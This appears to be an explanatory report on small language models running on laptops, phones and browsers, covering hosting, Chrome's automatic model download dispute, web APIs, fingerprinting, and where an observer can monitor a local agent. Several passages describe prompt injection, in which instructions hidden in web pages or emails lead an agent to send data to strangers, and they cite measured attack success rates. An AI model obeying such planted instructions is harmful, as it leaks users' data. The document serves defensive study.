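# Security Monitoring and Control of Small AI Models on Personal Devices

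## What is a small on-device model, and how does it run?

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer combines with input text to predict what text comes next. The computer repeats this prediction to build an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The largest models need specialised processors in a data centre, and people use them over the internet. A small language model works the same way but has few enough parameters to fit on an ordinary laptop or phone. A model of any size is called local if it runs on the user's own device.

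Organisations that want to know how their staff use AI have mostly monitored the network, since requests to a cloud service have to cross it while requests to a local model do not. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved AI software on company computers, points out that network monitoring misses local models altogether. Anyone who wants to observe or restrain a local model has to do so on the device, so it helps to know what each program there does.

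No standard defines how small a "small" model must be. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, defines it as one that fits onto a common consumer device and responds fast enough to be practical for one user. In 2025 that covered most models below 10 billion parameters. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, puts the typical range at 1 to 12 billion, with a few useful models nearer 20 billion. About 12 billion is a workable upper limit for now, though it will rise as consumer devices gain memory.

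### Why size decides where a model can run

Memory is usually the first obstacle. Mistral AI, a French model developer, estimates the requirement by multiplying the number of parameters by the bytes each one occupies. A byte is eight bits, so:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 8 GB, half the memory of a 16 GB laptop. At 4 bits each it takes 2 GB, which a recent phone has room for. Storing the weights with fewer bits is called quantization. It rounds every weight, which can reduce quality somewhat. Google also publishes versions of its Gemma 4 models trained with the rounding simulated, so that the weights adjust to it. It describes the results as nearly identical to the full-precision originals.

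Published memory figures tend to be higher than the formula gives. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, Google lists 26.7 GB at 16 bits and 6.7 GB at 4 bits, where the formula gives 24 and 6, because Google adds an allowance for whatever else has to load with the weights. The parameter count in a model's name can also be misleading. Gemma 4 26B A4B uses only 4 billion parameters for any one token, but all 26 billion must be in memory, which takes 14.4 GB at 4 bits. The "2B" in Gemma 4 E2B stands for 2 billion "effective" parameters and leaves out some large lookup tables. With those included, the model needs 2.9 GB at 4 bits, although Google has a special mobile version that needs only 1.1 GB.

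A model needs working memory in addition to the space its weights take up. While generating text, the runtime (the software that loads the weights and computes the output) stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far, so memory use grows with the length of the text. The University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* lists 2.4 GB for the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, plus 0.4 GB for a text of 4,000 tokens. A text of 128,000 tokens adds 11.6 GB instead, for a total of 14 GB. A laptop that handles short chats easily may therefore run out of memory when the same model reads a long report.

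### Four ways to host a model

Running a model requires a runtime, such as llama.cpp, Ollama or ONNX Runtime, to load the file of weights and carry out the computation, known as inference. The four main arrangements differ in which program contains the runtime. The operating system attributes the memory and processor time used for inference to that program.

In the simplest arrangement, the runtime is part of the application. Microsoft's Foundry Local toolkit works this way, according to the company's *Foundry Local architecture overview*. The developer ships a library with the application, which loads it and calls its functions directly, without starting a second program or opening a connection. The library then calls ONNX Runtime. To the operating system, a note-taking application with a built-in language model is still one process, though it uses far more resources. The application downloads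 its model the first time it needs it and can then run offline.

The runtime can also be a separate server on the same machine, such as Ollama. Other programs send it requests over a loopback connection, a network connection from a device to itself, by default at address 127.0.0.1 and port 11434. Ollama runs the model, while the program that sent the request may be a code editor or a ten-line script. By default, Ollama unloads a model after five minutes without a request, so someone inspecting the machine may find the server running with no model in memory. A loopback connection does not guarantee that everything stays local. Changing one setting makes the server accept connections from other machines, and Ollama also offers cloud-hosted models, so a request may be processed in a data centre unless someone has switched off the cloud features.

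On many phones and some computers, the operating system supplies the model. Android's AICore system service stores, updates and runs the model for apps, which never handle the weights. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, AICore has no direct internet access and downloads through a separate open-source component. It also isolates each request and keeps no record of inputs or outputs, which protects the user's privacy but means investigators have no log of them to consult. Apple's *Foundation Models* framework lets apps call the on-device model behind Apple Intelligence, and Windows apps can reach Microsoft's Phi Silica model through system interfaces. Windows developers can also use Foundry Local, or run their own model through another component, so knowing the operating system is not enough to identify which program is running the model.

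The browser can play the same role for web pages. In Chrome, a page's first call to a built-in AI function normally starts the model download. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how the browser tests the graphics processor and picks a model variant with roughly 4 billion or 2 billion parameters to suit it. Chrome later updates the model, and deletes it if the disk fills up. The page only exchanges text with the browser, which runs the model. In Microsoft Edge, too, all websites share one model that the browser downloads once.

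Browser makers isolate the model from the rest of the browser. Chromium (2023), the open-source project underneath Chrome and Edge, runs the model as a service in its own sandbox, which limits the files and other resources it can reach. According to a comment in the source code, the service "may process untrustworthy data", which is unavoidable if any web page can send it text. Firefox has a comparable process, separate from the one that displays the page. According to Mozilla's *HWInference*, only speech recognition uses it so far, though Mozilla expects to move language models there eventually.

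A web page can also load its own model and run it through general-purpose browser interfaces, without using the browser's model service. This is in-process hosting, with the page in place of the application.

### From model to agent

A model takes in text and produces text, so other software has to act on its output, for example to send an email. Software that does this is called an agent. Canale and Soulis use a practical definition in which an agent calls a remote or local language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, the file system or a browser. This definition covers both commercial coding assistants and home-made scripts of a few dozen lines.

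The loop begins when the agent program gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The model outputs either an ordinary answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. If the output is a tool call, the program runs the matching code, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model outputs an ordinary answer.

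Apple's *Expanding generation with tool calling* gives the example of a recipe app with a tool that searches a bread database. The tool takes a search term and a number of recipes from one to six. The model supplies these arguments, such as "sourdough" and "three", and the app's own code runs the search, so the model never accesses the database directly. Developers can also write tools that make web requests or read a user's contacts, and the system's existing permissions still apply to those tools.

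So a single action may involve three separate programs: the runtime that runs the model, the agent that runs the loop, and a tool that carries out the action. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers. These are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. An agent often starts an MCP server as a child process, which runs with the user's account permissions. This is why Canale and Soulis say a running agent is often a tree of processes. An agent that edits files with its own code, however, starts no new process.

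Designs also differ in how much they let the model decide. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* contrasts agents in which the model's output determines the sequence of tool calls with agents in which conventional code fixes the sequence and calls the model to produce particular pieces of text. The more the model controls the sequence, the more the text it has read affects which tools the agent calls and in what order.

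Prompt injection exploits that dependence. An attacker hides instructions in content that a model will read, such as an email, a file or a web page, so that the model follows them as if the user had given them. This can work because the result of a tool call enters the same stream of text as the user's request, and a model cannot reliably tell the two apart. The attacker needs no access to the device.

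*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested how often agents with no defence carry out instructions planted in the data that their tools return. The tests covered 15 models, 13 of them between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, on simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. Attacks succeeded in 2,322 of 13,935 attempts, an attack success rate of 16.66%. Within the two model families compared by size, attacks succeeded more often against larger models. This may be partly because larger models are more capable, since an attack counts as a success only if the agent finishes the attacker's task. Xu and colleagues ran the models on server software, so a heavily quantized copy on a phone could behave somewhat differently.

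### One request, from prompt to effect

In security, an endpoint is a device that a person uses directly, such as a laptop or phone. It is a managed device if an organisation controls its settings and software remotely. Many managed laptops also run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity such as programs starting, files changing and connections opening, and can stop that activity.

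Suppose a user on such a laptop asks a local assistant to summarise a web page and email the summary to a colleague. The assistant is a desktop agent that uses a small model in Ollama and has two tools, one for fetching web pages and one for sending email. The assistant passes the request to Ollama, which loads the model's weights if they are not already in memory. The model first outputs a call to the fetching tool. The assistant downloads the page, adds its text to the prompt and runs the model again. The model then outputs a call to the email tool with the recipient and the summary, and the assistant sends the message. An observer could monitor this process at six points.

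| Observation point | What is there in this example | What an observer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on disk | A file of several gigabytes in Ollama's model folder | Which model is available, but not whether anyone uses it |
| Runtime process | Ollama, with the model in memory and port 11434 open | When a model is running, but not on what task |
| Prompt | The request and tool descriptions, then the text of the page | Everything the model received, including hidden instructions |
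| Output | The model's text, including the summary | What the model produced, whether or not anything acted on it |
| Tool call | The page address; later the recipient and message | Which action comes next, while there is still time to stop it |
| Effect on files or network | A connection to the website, then one to the mail server | What the device did, but not why |

Now suppose the page contains a hidden line telling the assistant to copy the summary to a stranger. The weights and the runtime process look the same as before. The hidden line is in the prompt, but an observer would have to recognise it among thousands of harmless words. The tool call visibly lists the stranger's address as a recipient. Once the message leaves the device, someone monitoring the network sees only another encrypted connection to the user's usual mail server.

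How easily an observer can reach each point depends on how the model is hosted. With Ollama, the prompt and the output cross a loopback connection between two programs. With in-process hosting, they stay in the application's memory unless its developer records them. Apple's framework keeps a transcript of prompts, tool calls, tool results and responses for the app, but a separate security product does not automatically get access to it. The tool call appears in whichever program runs the loop, and effects on files and the network occur in the same places under all four arrangements.

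Existing security rules may cover only a small part of this path. *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, a detection rule from the security software company Elastic, raises an alert when Ollama accepts a connection on port 11434 from a public internet address. This catches a server that someone has exposed by mistake. The rule excludes loopback connections, so the request to summarise and email the page would not trigger an alert, with or without the hidden line.

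## Why are compact models moving onto personal devices and into browsers?

Software companies run models on the user's device so that the user's data can stay there, answers do not have to wait for the network, features can work offline, and nobody has to pay for a server to process each request. But the user has to supply the storage, memory and electricity, and gets a weaker model than a data centre could run. Google's Chrome browser, for example, downloads a model of about 4 GB without asking, which led to a public dispute in 2026.

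### Reasons to run a model locally

Chrome's scam detection illustrates the privacy argument for running models on the device. The model has to read a web page to judge whether it is a scam, so a cloud model would receive part of the user's browsing. Most of Chrome's generative AI features do send Google what the user submits and what the model produces, according to Google's *Managing generative AI in the browser with Chrome Enterprise*, updated in September 2025. If the use of this data for training is switched off, Google generally keeps it for up to 28 days to prevent abuse.

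The same guide suggests that companies sort AI tools partly by where the processing happens, then decide which kinds of data each tool may handle. One of its categories is data that must never reach a third party's servers. A company might approve a local model for such data and forbid a cloud model. But local processing keeps only the computation on the device, so information can still leave if, for example, an agent emails the model's summary to someone.

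A local model also avoids the trip to a server and back, and Google's *AI on Chrome* lists faster response and privacy as reasons to use one. The total wait still depends on how fast the device can run the model. Chrome's built-in model can run on machines without a suitable graphics processor, but it typically runs faster on devices that have one (Google, 2025). A data centre may well finish a long request sooner than a slow laptop would.

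Offline use is easier to establish as a reason, since a downloaded model needs no connection. In early guidance, however, Google advised web developers to use a server by default and keep the local model as a backup for when the connection was missing or unreliable.

Running a model on the user's device can also save developers money. They usually pay a cloud provider according to how much text the model processes, so a popular free feature can become expensive. A model built into the browser or operating system carries no such charge. Web developers who use Chrome's model also do not have to deploy or manage one themselves (Google, 2024). Browser makers may save money too. PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason* argues that Google has left itself the option of using people's devices in place of its own servers, though it gives no estimate of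 the saving.

Ordinary devices can now run small models. Quantization has reduced the memory the models need, and some processors now include a neural processing unit, a section dedicated to the arithmetic that AI models use. Microsoft built its Phi Silica model for the neural processing units in its Copilot+ PCs. Small models have also become more useful. The position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that they are now good enough for many narrow jobs, and that much of an agent's work is repetitive and does not need a large model.

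### What ships in late 2026

Chrome's language model is a version of Gemini Nano, Google's family of models for personal devices. It runs on Windows 10 and 11, macOS 13 or later, Linux, and Chromebook Plus, Google's line of more powerful Chromebooks. Google requires either a graphics processor with more than 4 GB of its own memory, or 16 GB of RAM and at least four processor cores. The computer also needs an unmetered internet connection to download the model. The model handles text in English, Spanish, Japanese, German and French.

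These requirements exclude many working computers. PiunikaWeb's (2026) guide to chatting with Gemini Nano in Chrome reports that its writer got a hardware error, probably because the graphics processor was too weak. Google says Chrome does not download the model if a device fails the browser's checks.

One downloaded model can serve several functions. Some of Chrome's built-in tools, such as its proofreader, add a small set of weights that adapt the main model to one task. With this technique, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), each tool doesn't need a separate multi-gigabyte model.

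Microsoft Edge uses Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. 0dev's news item *Chrome and Edge Require 20GB Free Disk Space for Local AI Models* reports that Edge requires 20 GB of free disk space and a graphics processor with at least 5.5 GB of memory. *Chrome may use an extra 20 gigabytes of storage on your devices* (Brinkmann, 2026) reports that both Microsoft and Google have raised their storage requirements.

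Operating systems also supply models. Apple's on-device model is part of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones, tablets and Macs. *How to Prevent Chrome Browser from Downloading 4GB of Local AI Model* (Cuevas, 2026) reports that switching these features off on a Mac frees about 7 GB. That figure covers all the features, so the language model alone may be smaller. On Windows, applications can call Phi Silica, and on Android they can call Gemini Nano through the AICore service. A Windows laptop could therefore hold one model from Microsoft's operating system, another from Edge and a third from Chrome, each with its own storage and settings.

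Users can also add more models themselves. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for others to download. Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.2 are open-weight families that include models small enough for a laptop. A user can run these in Ollama or llama.cpp without the developer knowing.

It is much harder to say how many people have a local model. Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* calls Chrome the "widest-reaching deployment of Gemini Nano across platforms" but gives no number. PhoneArena reports that Chrome has over 3.4 billion users and 64% of the browser market, but neither figure is a count of installed models. Many of those people use Chrome on phones, where its language model does not run, and many computers do not meet the hardware requirements. Even a count of installed models would be a poor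 measure of use, because Chrome can download the model for someone who never opens an AI feature.

### The dispute over Chrome's automatic download

Google announced in 2024 that it would bring Gemini Nano to Chrome, and added scam detection based on the model in May 2025. Users noticed the model file well before it became news, and in October 2025 *How to disable the browser from downloading model files* (vvanglro hulk, 2025), a post to a Google discussion group, reported that the model kept returning after deletion, even with the related experimental settings turned off. Thomas Steiner, who works with developers at Google, first replied that the download starts when a website calls one of the built-in AI functions. The user answered that no site they had visited had any AI features. Steiner then explained that scam detection also used the model, so Chrome might download it whichever sites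 a person visited.

The wider dispute began on 4 May 2026, when the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff published *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* on That Privacy Guy. Hanff had created a new Chrome profile on 23 April for an automated test of websites. The test software loaded each page and waited five minutes, with no keyboard or mouse input. Six days later, the profile contained 4 GB of model files.

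Hanff checked the macOS log of file changes, which Chrome cannot edit, to find out when the model's files had arrived. Chrome had created the model's folder on the afternoon of 24 April and moved the finished weights into it 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Chrome's records for the profile showed that it had measured the computer's graphics memory and rated its performance.

This is good evidence that Chrome can download the model without the user doing or agreeing to anything. It is weaker evidence of what started the download, because the test was loading websites at the time. Web pages normally cannot start an AI session until the user clicks or types something, which nobody did here. But Google says a page can sometimes trigger the download just by checking whether the model is available, if the profile is new and scam detection is active. Hanff instead attributes the download to a Chrome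 background-download feature that was switched on in the profile.

Hanff also found that Google had tied the background download and the settings for on-device AI to the same staged release, and concludes that installation starts before users can refuse it. The shared release shows only that Google switched both on together, although a user who does not know about the download has no reason to look for the settings.

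Other journalists could easily check the basic claim. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* describes finding the file, weights.bin, in a normally hidden folder on a Mac. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* gives the model's size as 4.27 GB and also says Chrome installs it without asking.

#### Consent and environmental cost

The legal argument rests mainly on Article 5(3) of the European Union's ePrivacy Directive. According to That Privacy Guy, a company needs a user's consent before it stores information on their device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. Hanff argues that the exception cannot apply because Chrome works without the model and people who install a browser have not asked for a model. Hanff also alleges breaches of the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, including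 its transparency rules.

Google argues that its terms of service allow automatic updates to Chrome's components, according to the news site DigiconAsia. The disagreement is partly about whether a language model counts as an ordinary component. Browsers regularly download security lists and other supporting files without prompting the user, and on Hanff's Mac the model arrived in the same batch as a list of revoked security certificates. But the model is far larger than those files, and much of what it does is optional. DigiconAsia reported in mid-2026 that no regulator had begun formal action, so Hanff's reading of the law remains untested.

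Hanff's second objection concerns the energy needed to send so much data. The estimate for one device is:

4 GB × 0.06 kWh per GB × 0.25 kg of CO2-equivalent per kWh = 0.06 kg

For 100 million devices the total is 6,000 tonnes, and for a billion it is 60,000 tonnes. Google does not publish the number of devices, so Hanff chose these device counts as illustrations. The calculation also assumes that network energy rises in direct proportion to the data sent, but it covers only one download, and every update to the model is another full download. The amount per user is tiny, so the concern rests on the very large number of users.

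#### Google's reply

In 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026), Google says it has offered Chrome's on-device model since 2024, and that the model powers scam detection and developer tools "without sending your data to the cloud". Google also says that Chrome removes the model when a device runs low on resources, and that in February it began introducing a setting that removes the model and prevents further downloads. 9to5Google found this setting on a Windows computer but not on a MacBook running the same version of Chrome. It also noted that Google advises web developers to warn users how long the model will take to download, but Chrome had not given users this warning.

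Parisa Tabriz, the head of Chrome, made similar points on X. Shah (2026) observed in *Google defends 4GB background AI downloads amid privacy backlash* that Tabriz did not directly address consent. Google explained in its reply why local processing can be better for privacy than cloud processing. Hanff complained that users had no say in whether to have either, and a setting they must find after the download only partly addresses that complaint.

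The privacy argument soon became harder to assess. In Chrome 147, the on-device AI setting described models that run on the device "without sending your data to Google servers". Chrome 148 dropped those words. The German technology news site heise online confirmed the change on one of its own Macs but could not establish the reason. Its article, *Chrome*, suggested that Google might want to combine local AI with cloud models or be preparing to let websites send their own prompts to the local model.

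In a later post on That Privacy Guy, Hanff offered three explanations for the change in wording: the old statement had been false, the system was changing, or Google's lawyers did not want to defend the promise. Hanff asked Google to say which was true and to make the model opt-in. A more ordinary possibility is that Google changed the wording because the old promise could mislead people even if the model still ran entirely on the device. A website that can query the local model receives the answer and can send it anywhere, including to Google if Google owns the site. The new wording is a reason to check Chrome's network traffic, but it does not show that Chrome had begun to transmit anything new.

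#### Local and cloud features in the same browser

The "AI Mode" button in Chrome's address bar is part of Google Search and, according to That Privacy Guy, sends every query to Google's servers. Much of the confusion comes from this button, because someone who has heard about the 4 GB local model might reasonably assume that the button uses it. The features that do use the local model are less prominent. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* lists page summaries, help with writing, tab organisation and scam warnings.

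| Chrome feature | Where the AI processing happens |
|---|---|
| Scam warnings | Local model |
| Writing help, page summaries, tab organisation | Can use the local model |
| Built-in text functions for websites, such as summarising | Local model, though the website receives the result |
| AI Mode in the address bar | Google's servers |
| AI help in Chrome's developer tools | Requires sending selected debugging data to Google |

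The second row is less certain than the others because, as Google tells its business customers, Chrome's AI tools use local models when possible but use servers when they need better results. A feature's name and the presence of the model file may therefore not show where a particular request went. Google also warns, on a support page quoted by Thurrott, that some AI features may continue to work after the local models are gone.

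### What holds local models back

Switching to the server gives better results because small models are less capable. A model with 2 or 4 billion parameters can summarise a page or rephrase a paragraph, but Google advises developers to consider a server for complex tasks. The strongest models of late 2026 are still far too large for a laptop. As small models improve, they can take over more of the simple work, but people's expectations also rise as the best cloud models improve.

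Storage is a more immediate problem, and Chrome requires far more free space than the model occupies. By August 2026, Google's help page listed a requirement of about 20 GB (Kerns, 2026, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*), while its developer documentation lists 22 GB. The installed model takes up only about 4 GB, and the rest is a margin that must be free before the download begins. On a laptop with 128 GB of storage, 20 GB is almost a sixth of the disk. Kerns found that Chrome took up about 1.5 GB on a Mac with the AI features off, so the model more than triples the browser's disk use.

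Memory limits the choice further because a model has to share it with the user's other programs, which is especially hard when the model is reading a long document. The 2026 shortage of memory chips makes this worse by raising the price of new devices. If people keep an old laptop for longer or buy one with less memory, it is less likely to meet the requirements for local AI. Running a model locally also drains the battery of a phone or unplugged laptop, which has to power computation that a data centre would otherwise perform.

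Developers also cannot count on the model being there. Chrome can delete it mid-session to free disk space, and functions that depend on it then stop working. According to Google, Chrome also removes the model if the device or its user has not met the eligibility conditions for 30 days. These conditions can include whether anyone has used the model. An application that must work on every computer therefore still needs a cloud model or a way to work without AI. A security team that finds no model in Chrome's folder today may also find one there next week.

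## What can a local model do on the device?

A language model only produces text, so what it can do on a device depends on the program that carries out its tool calls and on what the operating system allows that program to do. A 4-billion-parameter model can do very little when it summarises notes in an app, but the same model can erase a year of work when it runs inside a coding agent.

The table lists the common settings in order of reach, starting with the narrowest.

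| Setting | Whose permissions apply | Does the user have to approve? | What the user can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text feature with no tools | The application's, though the model needs none | No, but the user usually starts it | The text, by discarding it |
| Web page or browser extension | The page's or the extension's | Not for using the model in Chrome | The text, but not what the site does with it |
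| App with functions its developer wrote | The app's | Once, when the app first needs protected data such as contacts | Whatever the developer made reversible |
| Assistant that acts across apps | Each app's, for its own actions | Depends on the assistant and the app | Depends on the action |
| Agent with a shell, files, MCP servers or control of the screen | The user's account | Depends on the agent's settings | Only what backups or version control cover |

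### Text features with no tools

Many on-device features don't give the model access to tools. The model summarises a page or rewrites a paragraph, and the user keeps or discards the result.

Hidden instructions in the source text can still distort the result. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *Writing Assistance APIs*, a draft specification for browser functions that summarise and rewrite text, says browser makers should guard against this. If the text to summarise is "What is the capital of France?", the summariser should return something like "A question about France" rather than the answer. Browser makers can't guarantee this, since a model may not follow the rule every time. A failure usually produces a misleading summary, which does harm only if someone acts on it. For example, a user who pays a false invoice because of a bad summary may not get the money back.

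### Web pages and browser extensions

Chrome's Prompt API lets web developers' code send any request to the browser's built-in model. Extensions have had access since Chrome 138, in June 2025. Bogadi (2026), in *Intent to Ship*, announced that Chrome 148 would also enable it on web pages for all desktop users. Microsoft had planned to offer the same API in Edge with its own model. But Alex Russell, who works on Edge, wrote in the same discussion in May 2026 that Edge would keep it off for now, partly because sites built for one browser's model might break with another's.

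Several rules limit which pages can use the model. The draft Prompt API specification requires an encrypted HTTPS connection. According to Google's *The Prompt API* (2025), the model is available to the page the user is visiting and to embedded frames from the same origin, which roughly means the same web address. A frame from elsewhere, such as an advertisement, gets access only if the page grants it. Sites can also block all outside frames from using the model with a setting described in MDN's *Permissions-Policy*, part of Mozilla's documentation for web developers. The site's owner, not the visitor, makes all of these choices.

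#### Permission and computing power

Chrome does not ask users whether a site may use the model. In *The Browser That Brought Its Own AI*, Voss notes that browsers do ask before giving a site access to the camera, microphone or location. TrendAI adds that Chrome neither shows when a page is using the model nor limits how often it does so. The draft specification allows this, since it says a browser "may" ask the user to confirm a download and has no such step for later use.

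A page may have to wait for the user to click or type before using the model. MDN's *Using the Prompt API* describes recent interaction as a requirement for creating a session, meant to stop pages from using the model without the user's knowledge. The shared rules in the draft specification are looser and require interaction only if creating the session would start a download. A browser that followed them exactly would let a page use an installed model without any interaction. Where a click is required, one unrelated to AI, such as opening a menu, would be enough.

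This matters because the computation uses the user's own device. In August 2025 the Technical Architecture Group of the W3C, the web's main standards body, warned that sites could use visitors' computers to answer other people's prompts, as some sites once used them to mine cryptocurrency. Domenic Denicola, who had helped write the specification at Google, replied that the specification already covered this risk and that the group's review quoted passages that did not exist. The group apologised and reopened its review.

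Denicola was right about the quotations, but the specification protects less against this kind of abuse than the reply implies. It tells browser makers to prevent one page's use of the model from disrupting other pages. It suggests rate limits and abuse detection but requires neither, so a page could use a visitor's processor steadily without breaking a rule, as long as other pages still worked.

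Some developers want users to have more say. Cáceres, a W3C reviewer, argued that the browser should ask before a download and show how much disk space would remain. A rival proposal, Web Models API's *Models belong in every browser*, would require the browser to ask permission separately for each site and model, and let the user withdraw it later.

#### Who sees the prompts and answers

The page supplies the prompt and receives the answer, and it can send both to its own server. The model has no access to the user's files or browsing history, only to what the page gives it. The Web Machine Learning Community Group forbids browser makers from training models on what users enter, or from storing it where a model could access it later. Otherwise one site might obtain what a person had typed into another.

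However, the specification explicitly allows a browser maker to use a cloud service instead of a model on the device, so whether the text stays on the device depends on the browser. Chrome runs Gemini Nano locally, and according to Microsoft's *Writing Assistance APIs*, text given to Edge's built-in model never leaves the device.

#### Tool calls from a web page

Google released the Prompt API in Chrome 148 without tool calling. *Intent to prototype*, a proposal to Chromium's developers, would add it so that the on-device model could query other services and perform actions. Web developers can already emulate tool calls by writing page code that describes the tools in the prompt and runs whichever function is named in the model's answer. The developers of Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, have written such code for Chrome's model.

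The result is an agent that runs inside a browser tab and can do only what that page can do. On a webmail site where the user is logged in, it could send or delete messages. The browser prevents it from reading files on the disk or pages from other sites. An extension can work across sites if the user gave it access to all of them when installing it.

Denicola also told the W3C reviewers that prompt injection was not a concern for this API, because web developers write the prompts themselves. That reasoning holds only if the prompt contains no text from anyone else. When a webmail page uses the model to summarise a message, the prompt includes whatever the sender wrote.

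### Does the availability check reveal a visitor's hardware?

A web page can check whether the model is available without a click from the user. Voss objects that this lets any site learn roughly how powerful the visitor's computer is. Sites can combine many such details into a "fingerprint" to recognise a device without cookies.

The specification largely supports the complaint. The check can return "available", "downloading", "downloadable" or "unavailable", and the Web Machine Learning Community Group itself treats these results as a fingerprinting risk. With a single shared model, the result provides at most two bits, enough to sort visitors into four groups. If a browser downloaded a separate add-on for every type, format and length of summary, the Community Group estimates that the results would provide about 6.6 bits, enough to sort visitors into nearly a hundred groups.

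As a defence, the group suggests that browsers return "downloadable" until the page has created a session, even if the model is already installed. This hides whether a particular person has the model. But the "unavailable" response would not change, so a site could still often tell whether a computer can run the model.

DataDome, which sells bot detection, sees the check as a way to catch bots that misreport their hardware. Its *How Chrome’s New AI Web APIs Are Enabling Hardware Fingerprinting* reports that 4% of the web traffic DataDome observed before Chrome 148 came from devices that could run Chrome's summariser, and 50% came from devices whose hardware could not. The result for the other 46% was undefined. A visitor who can run the model therefore belongs to a group of about 1 in 25, which helps a site recognise a device but is far from enough to identify it.

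The "unavailable" result is also more ambiguous than DataDome suggests. A browser returns it if the page has no permission to use the model or asks for an unsupported language. A company can disable the model through its management settings, so a powerful office laptop may look like a weak one.

DataDome proposes a finer test that checks for audio support separately, because audio needs more graphics memory than text. In May 2026 this would have worked poorly on computers without the model. Reilly Grant, of Chrome's team, explained in the *Intent to Ship* discussion that Chrome at the time returned "downloadable" without knowing whether the model it would download could handle audio. Google was working on a more accurate result, which would help honest developers but also make the check reveal more about the device.

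A site that can open a session could also measure the model's speed. DataDome suggests asking the model to count from 1 to 20 and timing both the first piece of text and the rest of the answer. It found these speeds fairly stable on a given machine, but calls the method highly experimental and does not report how accurately the method tells devices apart.

### Apps and assistants

In an ordinary app, the developer decides which functions the model can call, and those functions have only the app's permissions. In Apple's example of a recipe app with a bread-search tool, a bad tool call returns the wrong search results. A tool that reads contacts is more sensitive. The phone asks the user before the app first gets access, but that approval also covers later calls. If a prompt injection leads the model to request contacts a month later, the phone does not ask again. A developer can limit the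 damage, for instance by having a messaging tool save a draft for the user to send.

An assistant can do more by calling functions in other apps. Apple's App Intents framework lets developers describe actions in their apps so that Siri and the Shortcuts app can run them. Android has a similar system called AppFunctions. For example, an app might publish a function for creating notes, which an assistant with a special system permission can find and call. In both systems, the app that owns the function runs it with its own permissions. Apple also lets developers require confirmation or an unlocked device before an action runs.

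Combining apps creates risks that their developers may not have considered. For example, if an assistant can search a mail app and send texts through a messaging app, a hidden instruction in one email could lead it to text the contents of another email to a stranger, even though both apps worked normally.

Websites may soon offer tools in the same way. PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers hands at last* describes a trial of WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets sites present their functions and forms as tools for AI agents in the browser. Google planned to support it in its Gemini assistant for Chrome but had not given a date. An agent with a local model could also use these tools if its developer supported the standard.

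### Agents that act as the user

An agent with a command shell can do almost anything the user can do without an administrator's password. Canale and Soulis give the examples of installing packages, scheduling scripts, configuring other tools and calling outside services. The agent can do these things because an operating system normally gives a new program the rights of the account that started it. This is true whether the model runs on the laptop or in a data centre.

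Local MCP servers have the same rights, as the protocol's documentation warns, so a server that offers only a weather tool could also read the user's documents unless the operating system confines it. Canale and Soulis also cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something, rather than just look up information, rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

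Some agents control the screen instead. The agent program sends the model screenshots, and the model outputs mouse clicks and keystrokes for the program to perform. This works even with applications that offer no tools. On a Mac, the user must first let the agent program record the screen and control the computer. The program can then operate nearly any visible application, including websites where the user is logged in, and those sites receive its clicks as if the user had made them.

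Whether the user approves each action depends on the agent program. MCP's specification recommends that a person should be able to refuse tool calls, but the protocol cannot enforce this. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's own session, where human confirmation is also optional but "can remain part of the workflow for sensitive actions". Approval is most valuable for actions that the user cannot reverse, such as sending an email or revealing a password. Version control can restore code, and a backup can restore documents.

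### How well can small models use tools?

To use a tool, a model has to write the call in the correct format and choose the right action. Software can enforce the format. Chrome, for example, lets a page restrict the model's answer to a given structure, such as "true" or "false". But a correctly formatted call can still be the wrong action, such as sending a message to the wrong person.

Small models are much worse than large ones at choosing actions. In 2026, Google reported its Gemma 4 models' scores on τ²-bench, a test in which the model acts as a customer-service agent and has to use tools and follow company rules while talking to a simulated customer. The 31-billion-parameter model scored about 77% on average across three types of business, while the E4B model, with 4 billion effective parameters, scored 42%. The smaller E2B model scored about 25%.

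Specialised training helps, at least on familiar tasks. Microsoft built Fara-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model released in November 2025, to operate a web browser from screenshots. In Microsoft's tests it completed 73.5% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses popular websites. On WebTailBench, a set of less common tasks such as comparing prices between shops, it completed only 38.4%. Newer small models may do better, but a score on popular websites does not reliably predict how a model will handle unfamiliar tasks.

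Long tasks are especially difficult because mistakes accumulate. If a model chose the right action 95% of the time and could never recover from an error, it would complete about 60% of 10-step tasks (0.95¹⁰) and 36% of 20-step tasks. Real agents can correct some mistakes, but each step also adds text that the model has to keep in memory, and a laptop may not have enough. Current small models can often handle a short task with a few well-described tools, but they are not yet reliable at long tasks, at following detailed rules throughout a conversation, or at operating unfamiliar software.

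Small models are unreliable, but they can still do harm. In their tests, Xu and colleagues found that small models do carry out planted instructions, and an attacker may need only a single tool call to send a file to a stranger. A weak model can also do damage without an attacker, for instance by deleting the wrong folder.

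## What has gone wrong with local models so far?

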